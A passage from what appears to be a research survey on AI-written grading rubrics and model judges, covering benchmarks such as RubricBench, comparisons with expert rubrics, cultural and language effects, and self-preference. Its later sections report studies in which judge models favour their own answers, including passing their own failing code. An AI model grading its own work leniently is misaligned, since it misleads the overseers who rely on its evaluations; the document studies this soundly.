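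Neither remedy stops graders' thresholds from moving, because people can apply the same written criteria differently over time. Giving graders feedback on every letter isn't a simple fix either, since it made people more reluctant to report a rare target in Lyu and colleagues' experiments. A safer approach is to mix in letters that the graders have already marked and check whether their verdicts change. Each grader needs to re-mark more than one letter. Zhang and colleagues calculated that with a single repeated idea, a person's rating would have to move by about 4.4 points out of 10 before the researchers could confidently call it a real change.

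## Do a model's criteria match those that experts would write?

Researchers usually evaluate a generated rubric by comparing it with an expert's, even though people revise their criteria as they grade. They either match the two lists of criteria against each other or have one judge apply both rubrics to the same answers, then compare the verdicts. Since the judge stays the same, these results mostly show how well a model writes criteria, rather than how well it applies them.

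### RubricBench

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test. It uses 1,147 pairs of answers that were likely to mislead a judge, taken from existing collections in which people had marked the better answer. A pair could qualify because the request was complicated, because judge models reasoned badly about it, or because the worse answer looked better, being at least 1.5 times as long as the other, better formatted, or more confident in tone.

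For each request, two annotators independently wrote yes/no criteria without seeing the answers. A senior reviewer then merged the lists and kept only the criteria they agreed on, usually four to six. Some criteria were only implicit in the request. For example, a walking tour for elderly people needs rest breaks even if the request doesn't mention them.

Each judge chose between the answers using no rubric, using a rubric it had written from the request, and using the human rubric. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each judge chose the answer that people preferred.

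| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |

Every judge scored higher when it wrote its own rubric, but the best reached only 60.4%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Human rubrics added another 22 to 28 points. When two people graded 100 of the pairs, they were right 92% of the time with the human rubrics and 61% with Gemini's, so a better judge would not have closed the gap.

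The gap was widest on safety, which makes up 7% of the benchmark, or about 80 pairs. Gemini 3 Flash chose correctly on 25.3% of these with its own rubrics and on 91.3% with the human ones. In one pair, the user wanted a graphic description of a real pop star's headless body. The human rubric required a respectful refusal, but the generated one required dialogue and sensory detail, so it favoured the answer that complied.

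Extra computation did not help much. GPT-4o-mini scored 48.0% when it sampled four rubrics per request and 46.8% when it sampled 32. Gemini 3 Flash scored about 57% regardless of how many rubrics it sampled, and rounds of self-revision barely changed its score. Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% when it was given just two randomly chosen human criteria per request.

### Two requests that nobody can fulfil as written

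One user asks for Java code that converts SQL database queries into queries for MongoDB, a different kind of database, and wants it "to handle all the cases", which is unrealistic. The human rubric requires an answer to acknowledge this, define the queries it supports, and write code for those. The generated rubric requires the code to handle every case and to use a particular software library and programming pattern, neither of which the user mentioned. One answer is a partial converter presented as complete, and the other explains the problem and offers a limited version. The second answer scores higher under the human rubric, but under the generated rubric it fails as incomplete and the first passes.

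Another user writes, "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings". The user gives no interest rate. Over 30 years, a single deposit of 120,000 grows to about 291,000 at 3% a year and to about 519,000 at 5%. The human rubric requires the answer to notice that the rate is missing, ask for it, and avoid giving a figure based on a guess. The generated rubric checks the arithmetic under whatever rate the answer assumes, so the answer that asks for the rate fails because it contains no number, while the one that assumes 3% passes.

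In both cases, the generated criteria required a good answer to do what the user asked, so they penalised the answer that honestly explained why it could not. But the human verdicts are debatable too. An answer that states its 3% assumption openly and invites a correction could be more useful than a bare question, yet it would still lose marks under the human rubric. The SQL request also appears in the paper's list of judging errors, where the judge's mistake is to prefer a skeleton answer whose conversion logic exists only as comments. If this is the same candid answer, it is honest but does little.

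### How much of the gap comes from the test?

Without a rubric, two of the judges scored below chance, which suggests that the filters strongly favored pairs that mislead models. The selection did not work against the human criteria in the same way, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary requests. Judges with generated rubrics did considerably better on the test sets in the *OpenRubrics* experiments.

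The generator's instructions may also have contributed. The highest-scoring automatic method uses a prompt for a checklist that tests whether an answer "strictly and accurately follows all directives in the original instruction". A model following this prompt is unlikely to write a criterion that rewards a refusal or a clarifying question. Researchers could test this by having the generator first check whether the request is possible and acceptable, and then measuring safety again. But other checklist methods also did badly on safety, so this wording can't be the whole explanation.

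A third concern is that people supplied both the labels and the criteria. If the people who labeled the answers and the people who wrote the criteria both like answers that admit uncertainty, human rubrics will score well whether or not that preference serves users. This matters most for safety, where the right answer depends on a policy the request does not contain. Still, the annotators wrote their criteria without seeing the answers, and judges using those criteria usually chose the answer other people had preferred. The annotators must have identified something that readers of such answers care about.

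Later methods have not done much better on these pairs. Tkachenko and colleagues used RubricBench for the preference test in which *Rubricon* narrowly came first, and none of the six generators they compared reached 60%, even though they had excluded pairs whose scores differed by 0.10 or less, which should have made the task easier.

Criteria written from the request alone can even be worse than none. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, tested GPT-4o on 350 pairs of responses from JudgeBench, a set of hard questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. Its accuracy was 55.6% without a rubric and 42.9% with rubrics it had written from the question. Llama 3.1 405B fell from 57.4% to 41.5%. GPT-4o's accuracy also fell beyond these hard questions, from 67.1% to 55.2% on about 10,200 pairs from a public chatbot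 comparison site.

Showing the generator eight sample answers raised GPT-4o's JudgeBench accuracy to 66.8%. The full method, the criterion-splitting rival to *Rubricon* described earlier, also gives less weight to overlapping criteria and raised accuracy to 73.3%. On the chatbot pairs, accuracy with sample answers stayed slightly below the level without a rubric until the criteria were refined in the same way.

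Self-written rubrics helped on RubricBench but did harm on the JudgeBench pairs. A plausible explanation is that many RubricBench pairs contain a bad answer that is long or polished, and even mediocre criteria make the judge less swayed by these qualities. GPT-4o wrote both answers in each JudgeBench pair, so they probably look more alike, and generic criteria can add noise without removing much bias.

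### What counts as a match?

Zhang and colleagues also compared the lists directly, with two measures:

rubric recall = human criteria that some generated criterion matches / all human criteria

hallucination rate = generated criteria that match no human criterion / all generated criteria

Suppose an expert's rubric for the refund letter requires it to state the decision, give a reason, apologise, and explain how to appeal. A generated rubric requires it to state the decision, give a reason, be polite, stay under 150 words, and greet the customer by name. Two of the expert's four criteria have a match in the generated rubric, so recall is 50%. Three of the five generated criteria match none of the expert's, so the hallucination rate is 60%. Politeness doesn't count as a match for the apology, because the study rejects a match when the generated criterion is noticeably broader than the human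 one.

Across five methods, recall ranged from 26.3% to 53.8%, and the hallucination rate from 54.1% to 76.2%. CheckEval, which had the highest recall, starts from broad criteria that people chose.

The low recall is a serious finding, but "hallucination" is a misleading name for the other measure. Greeting a customer by name may well be a good idea, even if the human list omits it. The measure also penalises long lists automatically. The prompted version of *OpenRubrics* wrote an average of 15.4 criteria per request. If the human list had five, and each matched one generated criterion, recall would be perfect, but about two thirds of the generated list would still count as hallucinated. The actual figure was 72.6%, so most of it could be due to length.

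A separate analysis in the same paper supports this reading. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated how necessary each criterion was to the user's request. It gave the lowest rating, meant for irrelevant or invented requirements, to 17.9% of the generated criteria and 10.1% of the human ones. The generated criteria were also more often very rigid, for example requiring exact wording. A model may be lenient towards criteria that another model wrote, but it seems unlikely that 70% of them were irrelevant or invented.

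How strictly researchers define a match can greatly change the result. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (Skalnes, Price and colleagues, 2026) compared generated rubrics with physicians' rubrics from HealthBench. The overlap score, which combines recall with the share of generated criteria that match, was about 0.5 when a model rated how similar the criteria were. It fell to as low as 0.1 when one criterion had to logically imply the other. Overlap figures from different papers are therefore hardly comparable.

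### The right topic without the decisive detail

Many generated criteria only partly match the experts' because they cover the right topic but leave out what a grader needs to know. *RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) gives an example from HealthBench in which a woman in labour at a rural health post with no surgery unit asks what to do if there are complications. The physicians' rubric rewards an answer for telling her to work with the staff on urgent transport and for explaining what to do about specific emergencies. The rubric from Qwen3-14B, a small open model, calls for transfer and lists danger signs but leaves out the staff's role and most of the practical detail.

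RubricRAG gives the generator physicians' rubrics for 20 similar questions. By the stricter of two similarity thresholds, this reduced the share of physicians' criteria with no match among the generated ones from 56% to 41%, and the share of generated criteria with no match among the physicians' from 56% to 42%. The new rubrics were also more repetitive. In the labour example, one criterion rewards advice to transfer and another penalises its absence, so the same advice counts twice.

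The examples also seem to have taught the model how to use negative points. In the rubric it wrote without them, five of the ten criteria deduct points for good behaviour. One gives −5 to an answer that "avoids suggesting any home management of complications without professional care". If a grader applied this rubric literally, an answer that met all ten criteria would gain 17 points, lose 17, and score zero. The rubric the model wrote with retrieved examples contains only one such mistake.

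Such sign errors may explain why physicians' answers scored an average of −0.035 under rubrics written without examples, compared with 0.366 under the physicians' own rubrics. Random examples were enough to raise the average to 0.397, so similar questions were not needed for much of this improvement. Similar examples did bring the scores closer to agreement with those from physicians' rubrics. Spearman's coefficient was 0.426 without examples, 0.466 with random ones and 0.495 with similar ones, and it rose to 0.545 when the model also skipped its written reasoning.

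Examples can also guide revisions to the prompt used to write rubrics. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), rubrics from the model Muse Spark 1.1 at first scored a model's text above expert human writing. Another model then repeatedly revised the prompt based on its failures, and by the fourth round the rubrics scored the experts' text higher. The procedure assumes that the experts' text is better, so it can teach a rubric generator their taste but can't test whether that taste is right.

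Missing details are especially harmful in finance. A criterion that asks for a company's debt ratio does little to help a judge that doesn't know the correct ratio. *FinAutoRubric* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared generated rubrics with experts' rubrics for 125 questions from three finance benchmarks. When a generated criterion only had to ask for the same thing as the expert's, five existing methods covered between 47% and 95% of the expert criteria. When it also had to include the value the expert expected, the best of the five covered about a third on two benchmarks and 46% on the third. Qworld, a method that covers many topics, agreed least with the experts' ranking of answers on all three benchmarks.

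Their own system uses two models to find the values, both following reusable guidance from human experts. GPT-5.6 Sol searches the web and runs calculations, then Claude Opus 5 reopens every source and checks every figure. The system's rubrics contained the expected value for 61%, 41% and 81% of the expert criteria on the three benchmarks. Without the review steps, the figure on the first benchmark was 42%. Models can therefore often find the missing values when the procedure requires them to, which suggests that the values are missing partly because too little work goes into finding them. This procedure costs much more than a single request.

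### Do models fail to write the criteria, or fail to choose them?

A generator could also produce the right criterion but lose it among hundreds of others. In *The Coverage Selection Gap*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) argue that this is now the main problem. They studied due diligence, in which lawyers check documents before a merger or a large contract. For each of four test tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol read 5 to 17 documents and searched them in several ways, such as clause by clause or by following one company through all the files. It produced 336 to 478 criteria per task, which covered 87.6% of those in the experts' rubrics.

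Because 400 criteria are too many to grade with, the researchers ranked them without using the experts' rubric and kept the top 60. Those covered only 34.9% of the experts' criteria. Another 60, chosen using the experts' rubric, covered 87.6%, the same as all 400, so the gap of 52.7 percentage points was due to selection.

Much of that gap may come from the ranking method, which scores each criterion by its average similarity to its five nearest neighbours in the pool. A requirement that the model wrote many times in slightly different words therefore ranks high, and the top 60 can fill up with versions of the same few points. The method is also being compared with a selector that has seen the answers. Still, two filters that used a language model did even worse than the similarity method, so choosing well is not trivial. But a single request to GPT-5.6 Sol, with no ranking, recovered about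 78% of the experts' criteria. Unless that list was very long, the model can choose reasonably well while it writes.

These recall figures are far higher than those in RubricBench, but the tasks are different. One expert criterion requires the summary to give a total contract value of $43.2 million, which the model can find in the documents. But the generator can't learn from the savings question that it should reward an answer for asking about the interest rate. The matching was also more generous. GPT-5.6 Sol decided whether its own criteria matched the experts', and no human checked those decisions. The search procedures also drew on expert rubrics from 16 similar tasks.

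Repetition helped little in both studies. In due diligence, more generation of the same kind added at most 1.5 points of recall, while each new way of searching the documents added between 6 and 10. Extra sampling on RubricBench also gave flat results, but the researchers measured only whether judges chose the right answer. The model may never have generated the missing criteria, or it may have generated them among too many others to select the right ones. Matching the combined lists from all 32 samples against the human criteria would show which happened.

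### Newer models and the finer points

Skalnes and colleagues tested models from the second half of 2026 with a method that avoids some of the problems with matching. GPT-5.6 Terra answered 105 HealthBench questions, and Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B each wrote rubrics from the questions alone. GPT-5.6 Terra then made as few changes as possible to its answers so that they met every generated criterion, and a judge checked how many more of the physicians' criteria the edited answers met.

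The edited answers gained very few of the physicians' criteria that they had previously failed. They gained 11% with rubrics from Opus 5, and the gain with the other two generators was not clearly different from zero. But when the answers were edited to fail every generated criterion, they lost between 55% and 70% of the physicians' criteria that they had previously met.

Part of this asymmetry is unsurprising, since an answer that breaks ten sensible criteria at once is likely to be bad by any standard. But the asymmetry also appeared when the researchers broke or fixed one criterion at a time. Breaking a single generated criterion affected at least one of the physicians' criteria about half of the time, while fixing a failed one did so in only 13% to 18% of cases.

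A likely reason is that both lists contain the obvious requirements, which a strong model already meets, but differ on the finer points that it still misses. Consistent with this, the generated criteria that the answers met were more similar to the physicians' criteria than the generated criteria they failed. If this explanation is right, generated criteria may work fairly well for detecting when answers get worse, but poorly for improving answers that are already good.

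This may not apply to weaker models. Tkachenko and colleagues trained a small model on *Rubricon*'s health rubrics, and its score under the physicians' criteria improved by about 20%. A model like this presumably still fails many of the obvious requirements, so it can gain more from the criteria that appear in both lists.

### How good are the experts' rubrics?

Experts' rubrics are sometimes at fault, but all these comparisons treat disagreement with experts as a fault in the generated rubric. In the labour example, the physicians' rubric awards 7 points for saying that light pressure may help in a prolonged labour, and deducts 10 for recommending light abdominal pressure to stimulate contractions. One answer could easily meet both criteria. Skalnes and colleagues also found that physicians' rubrics scored a physician's answer higher than a deliberately poor one only about 60% of the time.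 The poor answers came from a model that had tried to satisfy a rubric for an unrelated question.

Lee and colleagues found confirmed errors in the experts' finance rubrics. They also had three analysts compare an expert rubric with a generated one for each of 45 questions, without knowing which was which, and each analyst preferred the generated rubrics overall. The analysts work for the team that built the system, so they may prefer rubrics that follow their own conventions. But the result suggests that not every departure from an expert's rubric is a mistake.

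Some generated criteria differ from expert ones because they reflect a different idea of quality. *Rubric Spans are Label Representations* (2026) compares rubrics for marking short school answers. For one set of science tasks, the human rubrics assess the number and variety of scientific questions a pupil raises, while the generated ones emphasise depth of understanding. Automatic scoring was often less accurate with the generated rubrics. We would expect this if teachers had given the marks by counting questions, and it doesn't show which standard is better for the pupils.

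Experts also differ among themselves. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), people independently wrote rubrics for the same business cases. The rubrics averaged 10.7 criteria, and any two differed by 3.6 on average. In one case, human scores ranged from 0% to 100%. The automatic system's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.54 with human scores, close to the agreement among the human graders. Models' lists of criteria also differ from one another, according to the GER-Eval study that Chen and colleagues summarise.

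RubricBench, by contrast, compares each generated list with a single human list from which a reviewer had already removed the disagreements. Its recall figures would be easier to interpret if a second team of experts wrote rubrics for the same requests and these were matched against the first team's in the same way. A model's 50% recall would be a clear failure if the second team recovered 90% of the first team's criteria, but if the second team recovered 60%, most of the model's apparent shortfall would be ordinary disagreement between experts.

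## Whose preferences do the generated criteria carry?

Suppose a generator puts "apologises" in the rubric for a refund letter, although the shop's request doesn't mention apologies. The shop's staff may have wanted an apology without saying so. The company that built the model may have written principles that favour considerate answers, or the people who rated its training examples may have liked apologies. The criterion may also reflect the model's own tendency to write apologetic letters.

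The criterion reads the same in all four cases, so nobody can find its source by reading the rubric. To find it, researchers have to change one possible source, keep the others fixed, and see whether the criteria change. This is hard, partly because developers also choose the raters and write the raters' guidelines.

### The person who writes the request

Criteria that reflect the wishes of the person asking should include things that person wants but did not write down. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, a study of dietitians, maths teachers and lay users, gives some idea of whether generated criteria do this. It gave the same requests to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a minimal prompt. The lay users had all received nutrition advice or help with learning, so they resemble the people who send such requests, although the researchers wrote the requests.

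For a request about breakfast cereal, a dietitian wanted the answer to recommend cereals with less than 20% of the recommended daily value of added sugar and at least 10% of the daily values for fibre and protein. A lay user wanted a list of every ingredient and all the nutrition facts. GPT-4o wrote a criterion calling for "a detailed assessment" of the added sugars but did not specify how much sugar is too much.

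The averages below count the criteria each group wrote before seeing any answers.

| Theme | Experts | Lay users | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dietary information | 5.0 | 5.4 | 10.0 |
| Follow-up questions (nutrition) | 2.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Visual formatting (nutrition) | 0 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| Mathematical concepts | 0.8 | 0 | 4.2 |
| Visual formatting (maths) | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |

The models wrote a lot about the stated topic and little about layout, which the lay users cared about. So the criteria seem to depend much more on a request's wording than on its author's unstated wishes. The literal criteria in RubricBench are consistent with this. But the groups were small, and newer models with better prompts might do better.

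After the people and the models had been given three sample answers, some of the models' criteria contradicted the experts'. One model's criteria required the answer to explain how refined grains relate to the glycaemic index, a measure of how quickly food raises blood sugar, while a dietitian wanted the term left out. A teacher wanted a hint about an equation to stop after the first step, but a model's criteria called for the next steps as well. The people often responded to errors and gaps in the answers, while the models mostly turned features of the answers into criteria, so the models' criteria came partly from the three models that had written those answers.

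A generator can also go beyond the request because of how developers train it. *C2* (2026) trains a generator on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In a blind review of 80 rubrics from the trained generator and 80 from the original model, the trained generator's rubrics occasionally included requirements outside the scope of the request, apparently to separate the two answers more sharply. Such requirements don't come from the request, even if the person who wrote it would agree with them.

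### Principles written by developers

Developers influence criteria through the principles they use in training and the instructions they give the generator and judge. The instructions are easier to examine. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), which presents a method for training models on rubric scores, requires the generator to write 7 to 20 criteria and sort them into four categories. Essential criteria have a weight of 5, important ones 3 or 4, optional ones (such as helpful style) 1 or 2, and "pitfalls" (common mistakes) −1 or −2.

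The generator chooses the criteria for each case, but the point values reflect what the person who wrote its instructions thinks matters. Under those instructions, a letter that omits an essential fact loses 5 points, but a letter that makes a mistake listed as a pitfall loses at most 2. If a refund letter states the decision and also promises store credit that doesn't exist, it could gain 5 points for the decision and lose only 2 for the false promise.

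Some developers also tell the judge what to ignore. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) instructs its judge not to reward length, headings, confident wording or stylistic polish by themselves, and to cap a score at 40 if an essential factual claim proves false. *MetaRubric* (2026) tells the models that supply its reference verdicts not to reward "generic reassurance or unsupported certainty". These rules affect how a judge applies criteria, not which criteria a generator writes. They are sensible, but a shop that wants its letters to sound reassuring might choose different ones.

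General principles are harder to trace. According to Shan and Shao, the technical reports for Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 suggest that developers use rubric-like criteria in training or data preparation, often documenting them only partially. GLM-5's criteria for chat and role-play include expressiveness, creativity and consistency over a long dialogue. This list reveals some of the developer's preferences, but without the weight given to each criterion, it doesn't show what happens when creativity conflicts with following instructions. Shan and Shao warn that vague criteria and the way a system combines scores can hide whose values dominate, which is one reason they want the public to help write the criteria.

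Even a detailed public document leaves the model a lot of room for interpretation. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 400,000 requests that force a choice between two values. In one, a user preparing to address a company's board wants a paragraph saying, without caveats, that a move to cloud computing will definitely save 50% on IT costs. No answer can both fully follow the instruction and be fully candid about the uncertainty.

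Three judges (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) received the full text of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for its models, and decided whether five OpenAI models' answers to samples of these requests complied with it. Any two judges agreed about 70% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two graders, was 0.42. On the requests where the models' answers differed most, all five answers broke the rules in 9.7% of cases if counting an answer as a violation required a majority of judges, and in 49.4% if it required only one.

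Zhang and colleagues attribute much of this disagreement to different readings of the same principles. The experiment tested how judges apply a fixed text. A generator that works from a constitution has at least as much freedom, because it also has to select the principles that matter for the case. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of how models' stated preferences differ from those they act on, describes a similar problem in training. When principles conflict or leave gaps, annotators and training algorithms have considerable discretion over how to rank answers.

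The twelve models in the stress test also tended to express different values in their answers. Claude models put more emphasis on ethical responsibility, Gemini models on emotional depth, and OpenAI's models and Grok on efficiency. If the same tendencies affect the criteria they write, one model might give more weight to a refund letter's fairness, another to its warmth and a third to its brevity. This is a conjecture, since the study examined answers to deliberately difficult requests, and a Claude model identified the values in those answers. Researchers could test it by asking all twelve models to write rubrics for the same ordinary requests. To attribute any difference to the published principles, they would also need to train copies of one model on different documents and compare their rubrics.

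### Languages and cultures in the training data

If criteria reflect the preferences of the people who rated the training examples, two copies of a model, each trained on a different group's ratings, should write different criteria. Translating a request and checking whether the criteria change is an easier but less conclusive test. The studies of language described here tested judges rather than generated criteria.

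Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested five models as judges on parallel material in 25 languages, with tasks including question answering, translation and summarising. The judges graded the datasets' own reference answers, so a perfect judge would have accepted all of them in every language. Average kappa between languages was only about 0.3. Agreement with the English verdicts was generally higher for European languages such as Spanish and German than for languages with less training data, such as Telugu. Aya Expanse, which was trained specifically for multilingual use, was not noticeably more consistent than the other models.

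The low kappa makes some of these judges look worse than they were. GPT-3.5 was nearly always right on one question-answering task, yet its kappa was 0.14. It accepted 97.7% of the answers, so its verdicts in two languages would agree about 95.5% of the time by chance, and that kappa means they agreed about 96% of the time. Llama 3.3 had a similar kappa on translations, 0.15, but it accepted only 54% of them, so its verdicts in two languages agreed just 58% of the time. Its verdict on a translation often depended on the language.

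More recent work also finds inconsistency. In *When Languages Disagree* (2026), an untrained judge had kappas of 0.20 to 0.55 and accuracy of 49% to 74% on six datasets. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reviews other tests, including one in which judges agreed with people significantly less in Bengali and Odia.

None of this shows that the judges applied the values of English speakers. A judge that reads Telugu poorly will make mistakes even on arithmetic, where culture hardly matters. To detect a difference in values, researchers need tasks on which competent readers from different places want different things, and politeness is a good candidate. Shan and Shao point out that respectfulness in Japanese and Korean depends on honorific forms, which vary with the relationship between the speakers. The criterion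 "is polite" leaves out most of what the writer of a Korean refund letter needs to decide.

A Korean study shows how the choice of criteria can favour one kind of writing, although people, not an AI, wrote and applied its rubric. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, Park and Han (2026) analysed the scores that three students of Korean language and literature gave six school essays and 24 essays by models. The models averaged 71.8 points out of 100 and the school students 53.4. Spelling norms and suitable register accounted for 8.2 points of the gap. The models' marks were perfect for spelling and nearly perfect for register. The school students did better on natural Korean phrasing and creativity of content.

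The graders' rubric gave half its points to expression, compared with 10 points out of 45 in the national framework they had started from. But different priorities would not necessarily have put the school students ahead, because the models also scored higher on content and organisation and stayed ahead under the alternative weightings that Park and Han tried. The graders agreed poorly about creativity and natural phrasing, so giving those qualities more weight would have made the scores less reliable. A generator that selects criteria on which graders agree could therefore favour correct spelling over natural phrasing, even if nobody intended it.

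These studies do not compare the criteria one model writes for different cultures or political groups. A direct test could give a model the same request in several languages and ask local readers to write their own criteria before they see the model's. If the model's Korean rubric resembled its English one more than it resembled the Korean readers' criteria, that would be evidence that the model was using the same standard in both languages. A similar test for political values would need requests on contested subjects and readers from several parties.

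### A model's taste for its own answers

Most research on self-preference tests how judges apply criteria that someone else wrote. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had twelve models grade their own and one another's answers to the HealthBench questions, using the benchmark's human-written rubrics. They compared each judge's scores with the majority verdicts of five models from different families, and corrected for the judge's overall generosity. By this measure, GPT-5 scored its own answers 4.6 points too high on a 100-point scale.

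The other judges ranged from −2.1 to +10.9, and only seven of the twelve favoured themselves. The average bonus was about 1.4 points, nearly all of it due to GPT-5 and the small model Gemma 3 4B. The five-model panel is also an imperfect standard. If GPT-5 recognised correct medical advice that the panel missed, this would look like bias.

Pombal and colleagues avoided that problem on LiveCodeBench, where a program can determine whether a piece of code passes a test. Judges had to predict the result of each test. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to pass its own failing code as failing code from unrelated models. When problems were grouped by difficulty, the ratio was between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups and zero in the other. So the bias doesn't disappear when the criteria are objective. However, a model that misunderstands a problem when it writes the code may misunderstand it in the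 same way when it grades, which would produce the same result without any preference for its own style.

A medical study, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), found a more widespread effect. Eight models answered 620 questions from American doctors. Each model then scored all eight answers to each question on five fixed dimensions, such as accuracy and clinical usefulness, and ranked them without knowing which model had written which. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other models did. All eight favoured their own answers, from Qwen3.8-27B by 0.32 positions to GPT-5.6 Sol by 2.94. Revealing the names slightly weakened the effect, so hiding them is not much of a safeguard.

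Ranks and scores can give quite different impressions of the same judge. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, on a scale from 0 to 5, but ranked them 2.22 positions higher. This was possible because it graded all answers strictly, but its own less so. Averaging the score differences of all eight judges cancels out their general strictness and leaves a bonus for their own answers of about 0.17 points out of 5, or 3.4 out of 100. The bonus looks larger in the forced ranking because many answers were close in quality, so a small bonus could move one up several places. Physicians had not finished reviewing the answers, so the study can't show which judges were right.

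Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, found no such bias. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, answered 24 questions from Taiwanese national exams and graded all the answers. Each model's judges scored the two models' answers within about 1.2 points of each other on a 100-point scale. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the rubrics by extracting the official answers and marking rules from the exam boards' published papers, so the boards had set most of the standard.

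*ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) compares model judges with human experts on business and science tasks. Experts wrote the criteria and decided whether answers from o3, Grok 4 and DeepSeek R1 met them. When those three models acted as judges, each graded its own answers slightly more leniently than the other two models' answers on average, by 1.9 points for o3, 0.9 for DeepSeek R1 and 0.2 for Grok 4.

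The table puts the four results on a rough common scale, using averages calculated from the published figures.

| Study | Source of the criteria | Compared with | Average bonus for own answers, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ansari and colleagues | Five broad dimensions from earlier research | The other seven judges | 3.4 |
| Pombal and colleagues, HealthBench | Human-written criteria for each case | A panel of five models | 1.4 |
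| Wang and colleagues | Experts' criteria for each task | Human verdicts | 1.0 |
| Lin | Exam boards' answers and marking rules | The other model's judges | About 0 |

The studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because the bonus is largest where the criteria are broad and disappears where the judge can usually check an official answer. A criterion such as "How useful is the response?" leaves more to the judge's taste than an answer key does. When Lin removed the detailed marking rules from twelve questions but kept the official answers, the judges' agreement hardly changed. Removing the official answers as well cut agreement from 0.89 to 0.63, where 1 is perfect. The LiveCodeBench result fits this explanation, because those judges had exact tests but no answer key and had to work out what the code would do.

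The models and tasks also differ between the studies, so the pattern is only suggestive. A better test would have the same judges grade the same answers using broad criteria, detailed criteria and an official answer in turn, and measure self-preference each time. Ansari and colleagues ran a partial version by removing their rubric for 100 questions, and the bias barely changed (1.26 positions). They conclude that rubric design does not effectively control self-preference. That conclusion is too broad, because they removed a rubric of five broad headings and did not try detailed criteria.

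On HealthBench, self-preference was also stronger for criteria about communication and emergency referrals, and for those that deduct points for faults, but comparatively weak for criteria about following instructions. A generator that writes many criteria about tone could therefore give a biased judge more opportunities to favour its own outputs, even if each criterion is reasonable.

### When the model being graded wrote the criteria

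A model that writes the rubric could favour itself even if the judge applies the rubric fairly. For example, if the model tends to end letters with an offer of further help, it may add a criterion that requires one. Its own letters would then earn a point that letters from a model without this habit would miss.

Wang and colleagues suggest that DeepResearch Bench, an earlier test of AI research reports, may favor the model that wrote its criteria. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote both the criteria and the reference answers, and it scored by far the highest, with over 97% of the available marks on each of four dimensions. On ProfBench, where people wrote the criteria, GPT-5 led with 65.9% and Gemini scored 60.3%.

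This is a good reason for suspicion, but it isn't a controlled test of generated criteria. The two benchmarks use different tasks, and Wang and colleagues were explaining why theirs was needed. More importantly, Gemini had also written the reference answers, so it may have scored well more because its responses resembled those answers than because of anything in the criteria.

Separating the two would require at least two models that each write rubrics and answers for the same requests. The test would use no reference answers, and an unrelated judge or human graders would score the results. Suppose model A's letters beat model B's by 10 points under A's rubrics but lose by 4 under B's. The 14-point swing would come from the criteria, because the letters and the judge are the same. Human-written rubrics for the same requests would help show whether A's criteria, B's or both differ from what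 people want. The refund letters would be a convenient starting point because the shop could also ask its customers which letters they preferred.

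## Does a model write the same criteria twice, and do different models agree?

A 14-point difference in scores between two models' rubrics would mean little if two rubrics from the same model produced nearly as large a difference. To interpret it, researchers need to know how much the criteria vary when a model receives the same prompt again, when the prompt changes, and when a different model writes them. They also need to know how much the scores change in each case, because different criteria can still produce the same result.

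### Comparing two rubrics

Suppose a generator writes one rubric for refund letters on Monday and another on Tuesday, with equal weights throughout.

- **Monday:** states the decision, gives a reason, apologises, stays under 150 words.
- **Tuesday:** states the decision, quotes the order number, explains how to appeal, greets the customer by name.

Only the decision appears in both lists, so each list covers a quarter of the other. The Jaccard overlap, which is the number of shared criteria divided by the number of distinct criteria across both lists, is 1/7, or 14%. Dhole and Agichtein find the best match for each criterion in both lists from the other list, so the order of the criteria doesn't matter.

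Now suppose a judge grades three letters with both rubrics.

| Letter | Monday's rubric | Tuesday's rubric |
|---|---|---|
| C | 4/4 | 3/4 |
| D | 3/4 | 2/4 |
| E | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The rubrics have little overlap, but they rank the letters in the same order. This can easily happen because a careful writer tends to get most things right, including things that only one rubric checks. The scores still differ by 0.17 on average, and with a pass mark of 0.65, letter D passes on Monday and fails on Tuesday.

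The agreement also depends on which letters are graded. A letter written only to satisfy Monday's rubric would score 4/4 on Monday but 1/4 on Tuesday, the same as the worst letter. Comparing the text of two rubrics can also be a poor guide to which is better. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) gives a case in which one rubric looks better in a direct comparison, but the other leads a model to write the better answer.

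### Sampling the same model again

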